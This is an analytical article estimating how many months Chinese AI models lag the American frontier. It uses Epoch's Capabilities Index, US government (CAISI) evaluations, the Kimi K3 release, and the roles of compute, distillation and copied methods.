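Epoch measures capability with its Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing. The index assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model's expected score on a benchmark is higher the more its ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. This lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

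For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date on which the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time since that date, which makes it a backward lag rather than a catch-up time.

The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024 and is due in large part to a pause at the frontier. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model has led for even a third as long. Because of that pause, a tiny difference in score could change the measured lag by a year. By Epoch's latest scores, the best Chinese model in July 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, was less than one point below GPT-4. The lag was four months if the two count as equal and almost 16 if they don't. Six months later, the best Chinese model trailed the frontier by 9.6 points, but the lag was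 under four months because OpenAI's first reasoning models had only just raised the frontier (all calculated).

### The speed of the frontier

The months in the table are calculated by dividing the gap in index points by the frontier's speed. In Epoch AI's original data, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152.0 in December 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a gap of 7.4 points. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. scaling01 estimates faster trends for Anthropic alone.

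| Speed of the frontier | Basis | Worth of 7.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | Models without reasoning | 15 months |
| 14 points a year | Reasoning models since September 2024 | 6.4 months |
| 18 points a year | Anthropic, without Claude Mythos Preview | 4.9 months |
| 25 points a year | Anthropic, with Claude Mythos Preview | 3.6 months |

The same gap in capability is worth fewer months when the leader improves faster, just as a compute ratio is worth fewer months when compute grows faster. If the whole frontier doubled its rate of improvement, as METR found at Anthropic, the 7.4 points would be worth just over three months (calculated). The lag can therefore shorten because the leader has sped up, even if the follower is no closer in capability.

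Epoch revises old scores as new benchmark results come in. By September 2026 it had raised GPT-5.2 Pro to 155.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 146.5. This widened the gap to 8.6 points, or 7.4 months at 14 points a year (calculated), a month more than before the revision.

When the leader's full record is available, reading the lag from it is also more reliable than dividing the gap by an average speed, which can be wrong for the months in question. On 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the best Chinese model was 10.7 points behind. At an average of 14 points a year, that would be a lag of nine months. But American models had passed the Chinese level only five months earlier, in November 2025, and had since been improving at about 20 points a year (all calculated).

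### The US government's estimate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, reached a similar figure with its own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It also found that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

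CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 14 times as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro's (calculated).

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind, level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of benchmarks explains most of the disagreement with CAISI. V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, but 33 to 39 points behind on the other three (calculated).

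| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Outsiders can't fully check this result. PortBench is CAISI's own private test, the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are also private, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and has an interest in showing that they work. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and developers can't tune a model to a test they have never seen. Epoch AI also reports evidence that open-weight models, which include most leading Chinese models, do worse on private benchmarks. So the private tests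 are probably a better guide to general ability than the benchmarks DeepSeek selected.

A more serious objection is that V4 Pro may not have been China's best model. Like CAISI, Epoch rates V4 Pro close to GPT-5, with 149.2 points on Epoch's index against 150. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151. That would put China about five months behind at the time (calculated), although the difference between the two Chinese models is within the margin of error.

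CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), implies a shorter lag of six months. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

### Kimi K3 and the comparisons since July 2026

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and many commentators concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts K3 with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag.

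K3's lag ranges from about six weeks to five months, depending on the index. scaling01 calculated a backward lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's for general capability. Epoch's later score for K3 gives a lag of 4.4 months on the day of release (calculated).

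Individual fields differ even more. According to The Decoder, K3 ranked first in front-end coding based on human preferences, ahead of Claude Fable 5. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90%. The British and American testing institutes also found a large gap in hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

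Some widely quoted comparisons give the gap as a percentage, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores rise. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the performance gap fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. On Epoch's index, K3 was 3.2% below Claude Fable 5 in July, which was equivalent to more than four months (calculated). Percentage gaps also shrink when both sides approach a perfect score, as in CAISI's mathematics tests.

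By late November the outlook for Chinese developers had worsened. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). This is a forecast, but the lag could reach nine months without a collapse in Chinese development. American models passed K3's level on 5 March, so K3 was nine months behind by 5 December (calculated). Each month without a better Chinese model adds a month to the lag, so Moonshot's expected loss of rented chips matters.

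Estimates of catch-up time are about twice as long as K3's backward lag. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match it 11 months after that. Moonshot and Z.ai would need just under nine months if they keep to their own steeper trends. Forecasters at Sentinel give a 73% chance that a Chinese model will score at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027. GPT-5.5 Pro passed 160 in April 2026, so that would be a catch-up time of about 11 months or less (calculated).

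### Why the lag is shorter than compute alone predicts

In January 2025, leading models from outside China used about 8.4 times as much training compute as leading Chinese models, a 16-month lead in compute. If both sides had used the same algorithms, improving 3x a year, the capability lag would have been just under ten months. To reduce that to the measured average of seven months, Chinese developers would need to get 1.8 times as much capability from each unit of compute as their rivals. For a four-month lag, they would need 3.5 times as much (all calculated).

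In its April 2026 analysis of developers with little compute, Epoch AI found distillation the most convincing source of such an advantage. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of output from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, while R1 scored 97%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs for distillation. MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used (calculated).

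The compute saved by distillation is hard to measure. Distilling R1 cut the compute needed several-fold on one science benchmark and more than a hundredfold on the mathematics benchmark, which suggests that a few tests can exaggerate the general benefit. Across a broader set of tests, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its method. Epoch guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by "several times" without closing it. The advantage of 1.8x to 3.5x needed to explain the measured lag is well within that guess.

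Distillation also has limits. Smaller models learn less from it, and the smallest model distilled from R1 scored only 34% on the science benchmark, against 72% for R1. To make a model a good reasoner, developers still have to have it practise tasks at scale. Above all, they can't copy a model before they have access to it. If collecting the outputs and training a new model takes three or four months, distillation alone can't make the lag shorter than that, however much compute the follower has.

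Followers also copy methods. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek had its own, R1, by January 2025. Epoch's estimates suggest that R1 took a tenth as much compute as OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. But methods spread in both directions, since American companies can read Chinese companies' papers and study their open models. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend heavily on experiments, which shows that copying doesn't replace a follower's own research. Epoch sees no sign that companies with little compute invent better methods faster. Most of the major advances came from OpenAI and Google.

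Concentrating compute in a few projects also shortens the measured lag, since only the best model on each side counts. Moonshot's K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. On the day Moonshot announced K3, DeepSeek's best model was nine to 11 months behind the frontier (calculated). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have each held the top Chinese score at some point since the start of 2025, so a setback at one company may not show in the national figure.

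Comparing only public models understates the Chinese lag because it leaves out stronger unreleased American models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, when the best public model scored 156. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161. By that estimate, the public index understated American capability by nearly five points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year (calculated). In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back even stronger models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later.

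The hidden models often have a smaller effect on the backward lag, because that lag depends on when American developers first passed the Chinese level. A public model, GPT-5.4 Pro, passed K3's level on 5 March, so counting Mythos Preview from February lengthens K3's lag by only nine days (calculated). The hidden models matter more for catch-up time, because China has to reach a higher level than the public index shows.

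### Whether the gap is widening

In January 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Z.ai, said that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". The figures available at the time were consistent with this. The table shows gaps in index points and lags in months, all calculated by applying Epoch's method to its scores from September 2026, with and without the rule that treats scores within one point as equal.

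| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Gap | Lag with the one-point rule | Lag without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | Qwen2-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | 9.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 July 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May) | o3-pro | 5.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 January 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 8.6 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Fable 5 | 8.9 | 7 | 7 |
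| 13 August 2026 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | 5.2 | 5 | 5 |

The lag had roughly doubled in the year before Tang spoke. Six months later it was about the same, and then K3 cut it in a day from seven months to just over four. Epoch judged in April that the capability gap had not changed much, and attributed this to a similarly steady compute gap. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

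Other measures disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lagged by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025 and by four months between January and May 2026. The four-month figure rises to six if an open model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of open models at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and at four to seven months in a later analysis.

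Whether Chinese models appear to be catching up with the American frontier can depend on the starting point alone. From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to K3, the best Chinese score rose by 15.6 points a year, faster than the American frontier's 14. Measured from DeepSeek-R1, released less than four weeks after V3, it rose by only 11.9 points a year (both calculated).

The expected effect of unequal compute growth is small. If the compute ratio has grown as fast as Epoch's preferred trends imply, and both sides share algorithms that improve 3x a year, the capability lag should lengthen by 2.3 months a year. With the alternative trends, it should lengthen by one month a year. Between January 2025 and August 2026, that adds up to two to four months (all calculated). A single release moved the lag by almost three months, so we can't tell from the record whether this effect exists.

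The measured lag is evidence against a much larger effect. If Chinese capability had depended only on China's own compute, the lag would have started at about 16 months and grown by two to four months a year (calculated), and no measurement since 2025 is close to that. But the lag might have been shorter if Chinese compute had grown as fast as American compute, because distillation and copying may have hidden part of the loss. American companies and the US government are now trying to restrict distillation while tightening access to rented chips. If the lag lengthens in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from compute.
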